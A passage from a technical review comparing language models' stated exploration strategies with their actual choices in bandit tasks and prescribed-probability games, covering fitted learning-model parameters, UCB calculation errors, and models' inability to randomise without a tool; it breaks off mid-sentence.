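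The positive φ probably comes from the opening rounds. The algorithm tries each arm once before it compares averages, so in round 2 it always moves to the untried arm. The fitted model can predict that move only if the uncertainty bonus outweighs a perseveration bonus of 12.5 points. With the starting uncertainty that Zhang and colleagues set for their two-armed task, the untried arm's U is about 7 higher, so a φ of 3.25 adds almost 23 points.

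A language model could truthfully report "I try each arm once, then always pick the best average". A researcher who expected this rule to produce φ and ρ values of zero would wrongly reject the report, because simulating the rule gives a φ near 3 and a ρ near 12.5.

In the UCB rows, raising the exploration constant from 1 to 8 makes the algorithm's uncertainty bonus 2.8 times as large for any given history, but the fitted φ falls by half. Much of the extra exploration appears as a lower β. So if a language model reports a larger bonus in one condition than in another, its fitted φ need not be larger there.

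The simulated game also has to be as long as the one being studied, and parameters simulated for another study's task can't be used instead. For the greedy player with 10% random choices, ρ was 9.5 in games of 300 rounds but 0.9 in games of 10 rounds.

The researcher should also simulate rival strategies, such as "repeat the last choice". If the stated strategy and a rival produce the same fitted values, then a match with the values fitted to the real choices does not favour the stated strategy over the rival. This would probably happen often under an upper limit on β like the one Wang and colleagues used, because many nearly deterministic rules would be fitted at that limit, β = 5.

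### When repetition looks like avoidance of uncertainty

Perseveration and directed exploration are easy to confuse, because repeating a choice usually means returning to the arm the player knows best. Zhang and colleagues' second task had four arms whose average payoffs drifted over 300 rounds. GPT-4o-mini, told not to explain its choices, had a φ of −8.0 and a ρ of 6.6. Taken at face value, the φ indicates a strong tendency to avoid unfamiliar arms, and the ρ a moderate tendency to repeat choices.

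Calculations with their settings suggest a simpler reading, in which the negative φ produces most of the player's tendency to repeat choices. Because payoffs drift, the uncertainty (U) about an arm grows while the player ignores it. After a hundred rounds without a visit, an arm's U is about 9.1, compared with 2.2 for an arm chosen every round. A φ of −8.0 then favours the familiar arm by 55 points, while the ρ term adds only 6.6.

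The predictive scores support this. Using values alone, the learning model assigned GPT-4o-mini's choices in held-out games a typical probability of 36%. Adding φ raised this to 94%, and adding ρ as well made almost no difference. People's choices in the same task had a typical probability of 52% to 54% across the three versions, so they were much harder to predict than GPT-4o-mini's once φ was included. People's φ was slightly positive, at 0.9.

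The UCB algorithm had a φ of −10.0 in this task, even though it adds a bonus for uncertainty. One likely reason is that the algorithm's bonus depends mainly on how many times it has tried an arm, while U in the fitted model also grows with the time since the last visit. Zhang and colleagues take the negative values as evidence that the language models failed to explore effectively. They may be right about performance, but a negative φ here cannot refute a report such as "I give a bonus to arms I've tried less often", since a player that does this can also have a negative φ.

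Leaving out a term had a different effect in the two-armed task, where DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, had a φ of 2.0 without a perseveration term and 3.6 with one. The less familiar arm is usually the one the player did not choose last, so a tendency to repeat choices cancels part of the exploration bonus unless ρ accounts for it separately. Two studies can therefore report different amounts of directed exploration for identical choices if only one of them includes ρ.

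### Asking for reasoning changes what the fit finds

The comparison so far has assumed that the report and the choices reflect the same behaviour. Zhang and colleagues' fits show how far reactivity can undermine that assumption. Each cell below gives the value under the prompt that forbids explanation, followed by the value under the think-out-loud prompt.

| Task and player | φ | β | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
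| **Two arms, ten rounds** | | | |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.26 → 0.11 | 0.21 → 0.29 | 0.6 → −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.11 → 1.67 | 0.26 → 0.30 | 1.1 → 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.22 → 2.55 | 0.27 → 0.32 | 0.5 → 2.0 |
| People | 1.08 | 0.44 | 1.1 |
| **Four drifting arms, 300 rounds** | | | |
| GPT-4o-mini | −8.0 → −10.5 | 0.09 → 0.04 | 6.6 → 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −6.1 → −2.8 | 0.08 → 0.10 | 10.9 → 0.7 |
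| DeepSeek-V3 | −4.4 → −3.5 | 0.14 → 0.09 | −0.5 → 0.8 |
| People | 0.9 | 0.17 | 5.5 |

(The 2025 preprint gives the values for Gemini with reasoning under the label of a reasoning version of Gemini. The 2026 appendix assigns them to Gemini 2.0 Flash with the think-aloud prompt.)

A single decision illustrates the rise in directed exploration in the two-armed task. If the first machine pays 5 points in round 1, the fitted averages for DeepSeek-V3 imply that it tries the other machine next 97% of the time when it thinks out loud and 15% of the time when it is not allowed to explain.

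β rose in each model, so random exploration fell slightly. Perseveration rose in two models and fell in one. With four arms, φ rose for Gemini and DeepSeek and fell for GPT-4o-mini, but it stayed negative throughout.

Zhang and colleagues conclude in the abstract of the journal version that thinking makes the models' behaviour more human-like, and that the models explore about as much as people do in the simple task. The direction of the change fits this, but φ ranges from 0.11 to 2.55 across these three models, compared with 1.08 for people.

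The effect of reasoning also shows in regret, which can be calculated without fitting a model. Regret is the total reward a player gives up by not always choosing the best arm. In the ten-round games, reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3's regret from 10.9 to 16.6 points, probably because ten rounds leave little time to benefit from exploration. Over 300 rounds with arms whose rewards drifted, reasoning lowered the model's regret from about 3,090 to 1,680.

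Reasoning can change which equation fits best. Zhang and colleagues also tried a choice rule with a term that, when its weight is positive, makes differences in value count for more as the player's total uncertainty shrinks. For DeepSeek-V3, the weight on this term went from −0.71 without reasoning to 0.64 with it. The new rule predicted the choices slightly worse than the softmax model when DeepSeek-V3 didn't reason, and slightly better when it did. A positive weight matches a statement such as "I'll explore early and settle down later", which a fit with only a fixed β has no parameter to represent.

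φ depends on how much a model reasons as well as whether it reasons. In the two-armed task, o3-mini's φ rose from 1.2 at low reasoning effort to 2.6 at high effort.

Guiomar and colleagues found similar shifts in their unrewarded button-pressing task, where each press shows red or green and the player finally guesses which button favours red. Their model describes each player by four latent variables: memory, strategy, choice bias and awareness of which buttons are unavailable. They split strategy into how sharply the evidence guides the presses and how sharply it guides the final guess. They split choice bias into preference for particular buttons and inertia, the tendency to press the same button again. The table shows two of the language models they ran at both low and high reasoning effort.

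| Fitted quantity | GPT-5, low → high | gpt-oss-20b, low → high | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (0 = all evidence counts equally) | −0.04 → −0.01 | −2.34 → −0.05 | 0.08 |
| Sharpness of the final guess | 0.67 → 2.06 | 0.25 → 1.60 | 1.71 |
| Use of evidence when choosing what to press | 0.15 → 0.63 | 2.04 → 0.45 | 1.74 |
| Bias towards button A (0.25 = none) | 0.52 → 0.30 | 0.36 → 0.34 | 0.28 |
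| Avoidance of unavailable buttons | 5.1 → 23.9 | 2.9 → 3.5 | 29.3 |
| Inertia | 1.45 → 0.05 | 0.55 → 0.32 | 0.06 |

At low effort, GPT-5's inertia multiplied the odds of repeating a button by 4.3. At high effort, inertia was 0.05 and had almost no effect. Because 0.05 was the lowest value the fit allowed, the fit could not have detected a tendency to switch buttons. If GPT-5 had said that it avoids pressing the same button twice, this parameter could not have confirmed it.

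The memory values for gpt-oss-20b can be compared with its written reasoning. A value of −2.34 means that the second observation counts about a tenth as much as the first, and later ones hardly count. Guiomar and colleagues print the model's reasoning about one 15-round history at both effort levels. At low effort, it wrote, "We saw C twice both RED. So C likely biased. Return C." Those were the first two rounds, and the model did not mention that C later turned green twice. At high effort, it tallied all 15 rounds, found red on three of four presses of A and five of seven presses of C, and correctly answered A.

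In each condition, the text agrees with the memory parameter fitted to that condition. This is a single game that the researchers chose to print, so it does not show how often the two agree. A false conflict could arise if a researcher compared the careful tally written at high effort with a parameter fitted to choices made at low effort. The text would describe weighing all the evidence, while the parameter would indicate reliance on first impressions.

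The parameters should therefore be fitted to the choices made under the condition that produced the report. If the model reasons in writing before each choice, these are the choices it makes at the end of that reasoning. If it is questioned in a discarded copy of the conversation, they are the choices in the original game. Questioning a discarded copy is also the way to obtain reports for a one-token design like that of Wang and colleagues.

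A fresh conversation contains no record of a game, so a question asked there should describe the condition it is about, including whether the player may reason before choosing. If the question doesn't specify whether reasoning is allowed, the researcher can fit the choices made with and without reasoning separately and report how well the model's answer agrees with each fit.

The reasoning effort, sampling settings, layout of the history and exact model version should match too. Zhang and colleagues used the same name to request DeepSeek's chat model in 2025 and 2026, but the provider replaced DeepSeek-V3-0324 with DeepSeek-V3.2 in between. They warn against attributing differences between those experiments to the settings alone. A report collected months after the choices may likewise come from a different model.

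## When the model writes out a bandit formula and then chooses

Some language models write their strategy as a formula, fill in the numbers and then choose an arm. In the bandit studies below, the formula is a version of the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which gives every arm a score and picks the highest:

UCB(a) = Q(a) + C√(log t / N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average reward from arm a so far, N(a) is the number of times the player has chosen that arm, t is the total number of choices so far, and C is a constant that sets how strongly the player explores. The second term is the uncertainty bonus. Choosing an arm shrinks its bonus, and choosing other arms slowly raises it, because the natural logarithm log t keeps growing. An arm with no trials has an infinite bonus, so the rule tries every arm once before it repeats any.

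A formula like this picks an arm for almost any history, so a coder has little to guess. The model also writes down its intermediate results, which lets a researcher locate an error within a single round:

| Two arms to compare | What a difference shows |
|---|---|
| The arm the written formula picks when a program calculates it, and the arm with the highest score in the model's own figures | An arithmetic error |
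| The arm with the highest score in the model's own figures, and the arm the model names as best | The model misread or overrode its figures |
| The arm the model names as best, and the arm it chooses | The model acted against its own conclusion |

### Gemma2 with an instruction to use UCB

Schmied and colleagues told Gemma2 27B, an open-weight Google model from 2024, to write down the UCB algorithm, compute the value of every arm and choose accordingly. The model played 64 bandits of 50 rounds each and could use about 2,000 tokens of reasoning per round. A program read the values from a marked block in the reasoning and compared them with the true ones. The reasoning counted as correct if the same arm had the highest value in both sets, even when the model's numbers were slightly off.

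The table gives each combination as a percentage of all choices.

| Written values | Greedy choice | Optimal choice | Other choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right arm on top | 58.1 | 21.6 | 10.6 | 90.3 |
| Wrong arm on top | 7.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 9.8 |

The paper's summaries of these results differ slightly. The share of correct reasoning is 87% in the main text and 89% in the appendix, while the cells add up to 90%. The main text also describes 58% of the choices that followed correct reasoning as greedy and 21% as optimal, but these are percentages of all choices. Dividing them by 90.3% gives 64% greedy, which matches the paper's introduction, and 24% optimal. By either count, Gemma2 usually computed which arm UCB favours and then chose a different one. Schmied and colleagues call this a knowing-doing gap.

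One response, printed in full in the paper, shows where the error can arise. After eleven rounds, the model had pressed blue four times, green seven times and the other buttons never. It wrote a standard version of the formula, with a bonus of √(2 log t / N). It scored blue at 1.17 and green at 1.47, and gave the other buttons an infinite score with the remark "We'll explore these later". It then wrote that green had the highest value, and chose green. Both finite scores are wrong (they should be 1.58 for blue and 1.62 for green), but green's is still higher than blue's when corrected.

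In this response the model chose green, the button it had named as best. Its mistake came earlier, when it overlooked the infinite scores it had just written. The test compares the written values with the choice and ignores which arm the model named, so the 58% may also include responses in which the model named the right arm and chose another. In those responses the named arm would not predict the choice, whereas here a coder would predict green from the whole response but an untried button from the formula alone.

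Random sampling does not explain the printed response, because the model always took its most probable next token. In preliminary experiments, Schmied and colleagues also tried clearer instructions, telling the model to prioritise untried buttons and that an infinite value is strictly better than any other, but the findings stayed similar.

### What counts as greedy

Schmied and colleagues count a choice as greedy if it picks the arm with the highest UCB value among the arms tried so far, rather than the arm with the best average. A choice is optimal if it picks the arm with the highest UCB value among all arms, and a choice that fits both definitions counts as optimal. A choice can therefore count as greedy only while at least one arm is untried.

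Two imaginary players in a ten-armed game of 50 rounds show how much this matters:

- One tries nine arms in the first nine rounds and then follows UCB perfectly among those nine, never touching the tenth. It scores 18% optimal and 82% greedy.
- The other tries all ten arms and from then on takes the best average, with no bonus for uncertainty. It scores 0% greedy, because every departure from UCB falls under "other".

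The greedy column for Gemma2 adds up to 65% of all choices, so the model had at least one untried arm in at least 33 of the 50 rounds on average. The column doesn't show whether the model used the bonus among the arms it had already tried, because the choices of a player that used it perfectly would also be counted there. A single neglected arm can also produce dozens of "greedy" choices, one in each later round. The result would be easier to interpret if the rounds were split by whether any arms were still untried. While some are, the test is whether the model tries one. Afterwards, the useful rounds are those in which the best average and the highest UCB value belong to different arms.

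Another result from the same paper suggests that the failure is mostly due to trying too few new arms. Gemma2 27B earned almost as much total reward as UCB when a program made it try every arm at the start. It could choose well among arms it had information about.

### Exploration with reasoning, without it and after training

Schmied and colleagues also measured coverage, the share of arms a model tries at least once, in games where nobody told it to use UCB. With ten arms and 50 rounds, the 9B and 27B versions of Gemma2 covered 65% of the arms when they reasoned before choosing, and the 2B version covered 40%. Without reasoning, all three covered about 25%. Coverage stopped growing after roughly ten rounds, and for the 2B and 27B versions it stayed flat when the game ran to 100 rounds.

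Reasoning therefore changed how much the models explored, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' two-armed fits, where it raised directed exploration. Exploration also depended on surface details such as the arms' names. The 27B version tried almost 90% of the arms when they were named with numbers instead of colours.

A separate experiment tested whether the models repeat choices out of habit. The researchers took short random histories, repeated the last choice up to 100 times, and measured the probability the model gave each next choice. The 2B version picked the most frequent arm in 96% of cases even though another arm had given better rewards, which looks like strong perseveration in the reference model's terms. The 27B version did so in only 14% of cases and mostly picked the arm that had given the best rewards. Habit is therefore an unlikely reason for the 27B version's failure to follow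 UCB, although in this experiment the model did not write out any reasoning before choosing.

Reinforcement learning reduced these tendencies without removing them. Schmied and colleagues fine-tuned the 2B and 9B versions on their own reasoning, using the payoffs as the training signal. The 2B version's coverage fell at first but ended about 12 percentage points higher. Its share of habitual choices after up to ten repetitions dropped from 70% to 35%. An extra training reward for trying a new arm raised coverage from 50% to 70%. When trained without written reasoning, the 2B version barely reached the level it had achieved with reasoning and no training.

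Schmied and colleagues also say in the abstract that this training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but their evidence is indirect. They ran the UCB test on the 27B version because the smaller ones struggled to calculate the values, so they did not measure the gap in the models that improved with training.

### A repeat with three arms

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *PaperGuide* on Qwen2.5-7B, another model from 2024. They compared it with a version they had trained to draft a plan before searching scientific papers for answers. Each model again played 64 bandits of 50 rounds, this time with three arms and the UCB formula in the prompt.

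| Model | Rounds with correct reasoning | Share of those rounds with the correct choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.7% | 41.6% |
| The same model after training | 16.5% | 50.3% |

In their interpretation, learning to plan narrowed the knowing-doing gap. The second column gives some support for this, but it is based on only about 440 of 3,200 choices for the original model and about 530 of 3,200 for the trained one.

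The first column is odd, because guessing among three arms would be right a third of the time. One possible cause is that the prompt describes C only as a positive number, so the model and the scoring program may have used different values. The model may also have given untried arms a low score, which would make its reasoning wrong in every round until it tried them. Unreadable answers may have counted as wrong too. The experiment shows a second family of models computing the right arm and choosing another, but it gives a poor estimate of how often this happens.

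In both tests, the prompt supplied the strategy. Failing to carry out an instruction is different from misreporting one's own strategy, so neither test shows that a model's spontaneous account of its play is false.

### A different formula under the same name

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, come closer to a strategy the model chose for itself. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on five-armed games with a prompt that listed each arm's number of pulls and average reward, asked which arm to pull next, and did not mention UCB. In one training run, the model earned a reward of 1 when its choice matched that of UCB with C = 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The training required the model to write some reasoning in a readable format but did not reward any particular content.

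After training on games with normally distributed rewards, 98% of the model's reasoning texts contained this formula:

Q(a) + C√(log(N(a) + 1) / N(a))

In the printed example, the model calls its formula the upper confidence bound algorithm. But the logarithm contains the arm's own count instead of the total count t used in the standard rule, so the bonus of a neglected arm does not grow.

The consequence is easy to calculate from the example prompt that Chen and colleagues print. The table shows scores for the prompt's five arms with C = 0.5, first after the 20 pulls in the prompt and then after 300, assuming that all 280 further pulls went to arm 4 and its average did not change.

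| Arm | Pulls at t = 20 | Average | UCB, t = 20 | Variant, t = 20 | UCB, t = 300 | Variant, t = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.249 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.281 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 1.13 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.790 | 1.12 | 1.06 | 1.24 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.279 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 7 | 1.015 | 1.34 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 1.09 |

At t = 20 both rules pick arm 4, so this round cannot distinguish them. Arm 4's bonus shrinks under either rule as it is pulled more. Under UCB the other arms' scores rise, and arm 2 overtakes arm 4 at t = 56, whereas under the variant the other scores stay constant and arm 4 stays ahead of arm 2 until arm 4 has been pulled about 730 times.

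Arm 0 shows how UCB and the variant differ in the long run. A single bad draw gave it an average of −0.249. Its UCB score rises from 0.62 to 0.95 and keeps rising, so UCB will eventually return to it, though not before about round 600 if arm 4 keeps its average. The variant's score for arm 0 stays at 0.17. As long as arm 4 averages 1.015, a player using the variant never returns to arms 0, 1 or 3, even if one of them is the best.

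A coder who noted only that the model "uses UCB" would predict arm 2 at t = 300. The model would probably choose arm 4, and the coder would record a conflict between words and behaviour, even though the formula the model wrote out predicts arm 4.

Researchers also use the name "UCB" loosely. After training on games with rewards of 0 or 1, a second model converged on a bonus of C/√N(a), which Chen and colleagues describe as another greedy variant of UCB. Schmied and colleagues used the same bonus, with C = 1, in the expert UCB demonstrations they wrote to train their own models.

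The formula a language model writes also affects how its stated strategy relates to φ, the fitted parameter for directed exploration. In the fits by Zhang and colleagues, with stable payoffs, the uncertainty U(a) shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N(a) and does not change while the player chooses other arms. A bonus of C/√N(a) therefore corresponds closely to a constant φ. The standard UCB bonus has an extra factor of √(log t), which grows by 57% between rounds 10 and 300, and a constant φ cannot represent that growth. The learning model would therefore fit a language model that states the standard formula and follows it exactly slightly worse than one that follows the C/√N(a) variant.

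### Match rate and its baseline

Chen and colleagues tested the formula the model wrote out, a variant of the standard UCB rule it had been trained to imitate. In every round, they applied both rules to the model's own counts and averages and checked whether each rule's choice matched the model's. The written variant had the higher match rate.

The baseline for these match rates is high because UCB picks the arm with the best average most of the time. Chen and colleagues report how often each player picked that arm, which is also how often the player's choices matched the rule "pick the best average". The last two columns convert these percentages into the number of choices per game that went to other arms.

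| Player | Best average, rounds 1–50 | Best average, rounds 1–300 | Other choices, rounds 1–50 | Other choices, rounds 51–300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard UCB | 83.3% | 95.4% | 8 | 5 |
| Qwen, trained on written UCB calculations | 83.5% | 95.5% | 8 | 5 |
| Qwen, rewarded for matching UCB's choices | 85.4% | 97.0% | 7 | 2 |

Always picking the arm with the best average would match 97% of the rewarded model's choices over a full game. The variant's match rate is weak evidence about the bonus unless it exceeds 97%, or the variant does better than this simpler rule on the rounds where the two disagree. Chen and colleagues compare the variant only with standard UCB.

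The last column gives some independent support for the written formula. The model trained on worked calculations writes the standard rule, and after round 50 it chooses an arm other than the one with the best average about as often as UCB does. The model that writes the variant does so less than half as often, as one would expect if its bonuses had stopped growing. However, a general tendency to choose the arm with the best average would have the same effect, and there is evidence of that tendency. When this model's choice differed from the variant's, more than 86% of the time the model made the greedy choice (the arm with the best average) while the variant recommended exploring. The Gemma2 test uses "greedy" in a different sense.

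Chen and colleagues trace this tendency to the training reward. As a game goes on, UCB increasingly chooses the arm with the best average, so a model can earn most of the reward for imitating UCB by simply choosing that arm. The trained model earned slightly more than UCB, averaging 1.05 per round against 1.04. It also abandoned the best arm more often, never choosing it from round 150 onwards in 6 of 64 games (9.4%), compared with 3 of 64 (4.7%) for UCB. The direction of this difference fits the formula, but its size is uncertain with so few games.

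### Correct formulas with wrong numbers

The remaining mismatches come partly from arithmetic. In one printed response, the rewarded model applies its formula with C = 1 but leaves out the square root when calculating the bonuses for three of the five arms. For an arm with two pulls, it writes 0.549 instead of 0.741. The error doesn't affect the choice, because the leading arm is ahead by almost two points. If the scores were closer, it could, and a program that applied the formula correctly would then report a mismatch even though the model had followed its own figures. Comparing the choice with both the model's written scores and the recalculated ones identifies these cases.

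Arithmetic errors may explain where the variant came from. Early in training, the model wrote the standard formula with log t but often miscalculated it. Chen and colleagues suspect that training then penalised the formula for failures that these errors caused. If so, training changed the model's stated strategy and its choices together, which would help explain how closely they agree.

A model that had learned from worked examples showed the clearest mismatch between calculation and choice. Its training games had rewards of 0 or 1, and its examples showed every step of the UCB calculation. In games of this kind, it matched UCB's choices well. In games with normally distributed rewards, where averages can be negative, it still wrote out the calculation but made mistakes in simple sums and then ignored the results. In one of these settings, it chose an arm other than the one it had scored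 highest 78% of the time. Lowering all the average rewards by 1 raised this to 89%, and raising them by 1 cut it to 44%.

That result shows the risk of checking a model's words in one version of a task and relying on them in another. A model trained the same way on normally distributed rewards kept a high match rate in every setting tested, although its calculation errors jumped at round 51, just after the point where its training games ended.

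No one seems to have repeated either the Gemma2 or the Qwen analysis on a 2026 model. Current models are far better at arithmetic, so arithmetic errors probably cause less mismatch now, but better arithmetic would not by itself make a model act on an infinite score. A study of recent models by Akke and colleagues, which used chemistry and biology tasks instead of bandits, suggests how to separate these two problems. The models' stated intention to explore was a poor guide to how much they explored. When they could use a tool that estimated uncertainty for them, the intention correlated positively with all three measures of exploration, though the models still explored less than the tool's own selection rules would have.

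The equivalent bandit test would give the model the correct UCB score for every arm, with infinity for the untried ones, and ask it to follow the rule. If the model then picks the top-scoring arm, its earlier failures came from the calculation. If it still writes that it will explore later and picks a familiar arm, correcting the calculation will not fix the failures.

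## When the stated strategy calls for random choice

A UCB formula always picks the same arm given the same history, but a language model might state a strategy that calls for random choice. "I explore 10% of the time" means choosing a random arm on 10% of rounds and the best-looking arm on the rest. "I sample in proportion to my beliefs" means choosing each arm with the probability that it is the best one, a rule called Thompson sampling. In *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling with Infinite Action Spaces* (2025), the player draws one possible set of payoffs from its current beliefs, takes the arm that would be best if the draw were true, and adds the reward to its history.

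Both rules need a random draw on every round. A language model can get one from token sampling, in which a program picks each token at random according to the probabilities the model assigns. To explore at random on 10% of rounds with two arms, a model that answers in one token could put 5% of the probability on the worse arm. A model that reasons first could write down a random number and act on it. A model that does neither takes the best-looking arm every time, even if its stated strategy includes exploring.

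A fit to those choices would show a very high β and no random exploration. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, making 10% of a greedy player's choices random sharply lowered its β. The lack of exploration would also be clear from the raw choices, because with two arms, a player that follows the 10% rule has only a 0.6% chance of never choosing the worse-looking arm in 100 rounds. A language model that states the rule but never leaves the leading arm has misdescribed its choices, though it may have sincerely described the rule it meant to follow. The mismatch would then be a knowing-doing gap caused by the missing random draw. A β at the upper limit of a fit, as in the one-token games of Wang and colleagues, cannot distinguish this model from one that never meant to explore.

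### Six models with prescribed probabilities

Joshua Foster's *Do Language Models Mix?*, published in November 2026, tests random choice on its own, using a task with no payoffs and no opponent. Foster gave each model two letters and told it to choose one with a stated probability and the other with the remaining probability. Foster used nine probabilities between 1% and 99%, varied the letters and their order, and started a new conversation for each decision. Each open-weight model made 480 decisions per probability, and each commercial model made 120.

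The table shows the results when the models reasoned before choosing, with and without a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. The middle columns cover the eight unequal probabilities, for which perfect sampling would produce the less likely letter 17.3% of the time. The error is the average gap, in percentage points, between the prescribed and observed frequencies.

| Model | Less likely letter, no tool | Less likely letter, with tool | Mean error, no tool | Mean error, with tool |
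|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 18.6% | 16.8 | 2.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.6% | 18.5% | 18.7 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 17.5% | 15.5 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 17.3% | 17.6 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0% | 17.4% | 18.4 | 1.4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 1.2% | 17.4% | 18.7 | 1.0 |

Without the tool, the models treated "choose J with probability 2/3" almost exactly like "choose J". Always choosing the likelier letter gives an error of 15.4 points from the unequal probabilities alone, so the differences between the models come almost entirely from the 50% case. In that case, the models chose the letter named in the instruction between 51% (Gemini) and 90% (Nemotron) of the time. Even Gemini's 51% is an average of 35% when the prompt listed that letter first and 67% when that letter came second.

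Reasoning made the choices more deterministic. When Qwen answered immediately, its mean error was 9.1 points, half what it was with reasoning. Raising the sampling temperature, which spreads probability over less likely tokens, improved Qwen's immediate answers up to a point. Gemma's immediate answers never included the less likely letter at temperatures up to 1.5.

The reasoning texts often described a draw that cannot have been random. Foster searched them for phrases such as "the random number is" followed by a digit, and found an imagined outcome in 64.5% of Gemma's replies. At least 2,300 of those replies concerned unequal probabilities, and all of these ended with the more likely letter. In 88% of Nemotron's replies and 68% of Qwen's, the search found a statement that the model could not produce a random outcome. These searches only count mentions, and for the commercial models they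 cover only the provider's summary of the reasoning. Still, a coder should not accept "I rolled a 7, so I explore" as evidence that a draw took place.

With the tool, the errors fell to about the level that chance alone would produce in a perfect player (2.5 points for the commercial models and 1.3 for the open-weight ones). The tool supplied only a random number, so the model still had to decide whether to request it, what threshold to apply and which letter to choose. The models requested a draw in at least 99.5% of decisions. In all but eight of those, the final letter followed from the number under one of two correct rules: choose the named letter if the draw is below its probability, or choose it if the draw falls in an equally long range at the top. The models could therefore turn a stated probability into a working procedure and lacked only the random number.

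### Alternation and quotas

A bandit player usually sees its earlier choices. To test the effect of seeing them, Foster had each model make ten decisions in a row under the same prescribed probability, with its previous choices listed in the prompt.

At 50%, the record brought five of the six models to an overall share between 49% and 55%. They got there by alternating, switching letters on 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, compared with about 50% for a fair coin. All 48 of Gemma's sequences and 46 of Qwen's 48 contained exactly five of each letter. Independent draws would produce that split in about 12 of 48 sequences. Nemotron, the exception, switched on 41% of decisions and kept a preference for the named letter.

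Alternation cannot produce an unequal split. When the probabilities were unequal, the commercial models and Nemotron mostly kept choosing the likelier letter, while Gemma and Qwen chose each letter a nearly fixed number of times per sequence. Told to choose a letter with probability 1/3, Gemma chose it exactly three times in 44 of its 48 sequences, and Qwen did so in 41. Independent draws would again give about 12 such sequences. Both models almost never chose the less likely letter on the first decision of a sequence.

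Foster did not fit a learning model to these sequences, so the result of a bandit fit has to be inferred. In the reference model, when two arms have equal estimated values and equal uncertainty bonuses, the player switches with probability 1/(1 + e^ρ), where ρ is the perseveration parameter. A switching rate of 80% gives a ρof about −1.4, and a rate of 99% gives about −4.6. If a player said it tossed a coin between equal arms and really did so, its ρ would be zero. The fit would therefore yield negative perseveration for a language model whose stated strategy was random choice.

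Quota filling could also mislead a fit, though this too is an inference. The reference model has no term that counts past choices against a target. A quota favours the arm that is behind its share, and an arm with few trials usually has a larger uncertainty bonus. The fit could therefore return a positive φ, which would be mistaken for directed exploration.

Diagnosing alternation requires looking at the size of ρ, not only its sign. In the four-armed task of Zhang and colleagues, ρ was negative for DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini at high effort and Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking, but it was also negative for simulated UCB and Thompson sampling, which have no rule against repeating a choice. On the reference model's scale, these values lie between about −0.1 and −0.4, whereas alternation would give −1.4 or lower.

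A player that explores on every tenth round explores 10% of the time, and in a bandit with stable payoffs it may learn as much as one that explores at random. Its behavior matches a stated strategy of exploring 10% of the time, but contradicts a statement that each round has an independent 10% chance of exploration. Coders should therefore record whether a statement describes a frequency or a random draw on each round.

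### From a computed mix to a single action

In the prescribed-probability task, the prompt supplies the rule. In Foster's other experiment, a two-player game, the models work out their own probabilities, which shows more directly how they go from stating a strategy to acting on it. Row chooses Top or Bottom and wants to match Column, who chooses Left or Right and wants to mismatch. Matching on Top and Left pays Row k times the base prize, where k is 2, 4 or 8.

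In equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so each player's probabilities must make the other's two actions equally good. Column's prizes do not depend on k, so Row should choose Top half the time at every k. Column should choose Left with probability 1/k, which is 12.5% when k is 8. With reasoning and no tool, all six models chose Top as Row in at least 95% of replies when k was 8.

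To see how the models reached their choices, Foster read 68 full replies, drawn at random from games with k of 4 or 8 and a base prize of $100. The sample had 20 replies each from Haiku and Gemini, 16 from Gemma and 12 from Qwen. Foster gave each reply three codes: how the model evaluated the game, what reason it gave for its final choice, and any further observation, such as whether it worked out the equilibrium correctly. Foster defined the categories after looking at replies, so the coding describes this sample and does not test a prediction.

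In all 48 sampled replies from Gemma, Qwen and Haiku, the model computed an equilibrium mix, correctly in 45 cases, and then argued for one action. In one reply, Gemma wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then added "But since I have to pick one" and chose Top. Many replies that chose Right as Column cited its higher equilibrium probability, treating 75% or 87.5% as a reason to choose Right every time. When Gemma and Haiku chose Left, they used the players' joint earnings to break the tie. Gemini reasoned mainly from a prediction of what the opponent would do.

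As Column with k at 8, Gemma chose Left in 14.7% of replies and Haiku in 16.7%, close to the equilibrium of 12.5%, yet none of the sampled replies from these models chose an action by a random draw. Choice frequencies alone would not have revealed this. Random token sampling apparently determined which argument a reply developed, and the argument then determined the action. A bandit fit would count such variation as random exploration, so a moderate β does not confirm a report of deliberate randomising.

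Pooling replies across prompt orders can also make a fixed rule look like random choice. With k at 2, Gemma as Row chose whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies. It chose Top exactly 50% of the time overall only because Foster listed each action first equally often. In a bandit study, researchers should check β separately for each order and labelling of the arms.

### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

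The contrast between knowing a probability and acting on it also appears outside games. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave GPT-4o a distribution and asked it for one outcome at a time, 200 times per distribution. When the distribution was 70% A and 30% B, it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time.

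They measured error as total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between target and observed probabilities, which ranges from 0 to 1. Across five targets, the average error was 0.52 when the model gave one outcome per call and 0.03 when it described the distribution in a single call, either as probabilities or as a list of 20 outcomes. But the lists came out in nearly the same order each time, much like the quotas in Foster's sequences, so they were not sets of independent draws.

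A higher temperature would not help, because the model's token probabilities are too uneven. Without any instruction about frequencies, A was about 665 times as probable as B. Instructing the model to produce A 70% of the time raised that ratio to about 2.5 million. At that ratio, a 70/30 split would require a temperature near 17, but the provider's maximum is 2.

Jang and colleagues also told the model to follow an explicit procedure: write a random number between 0 and 1, then pick the option whose range contains it. The average error was still 0.48, and the written numbers reveal two different faults:

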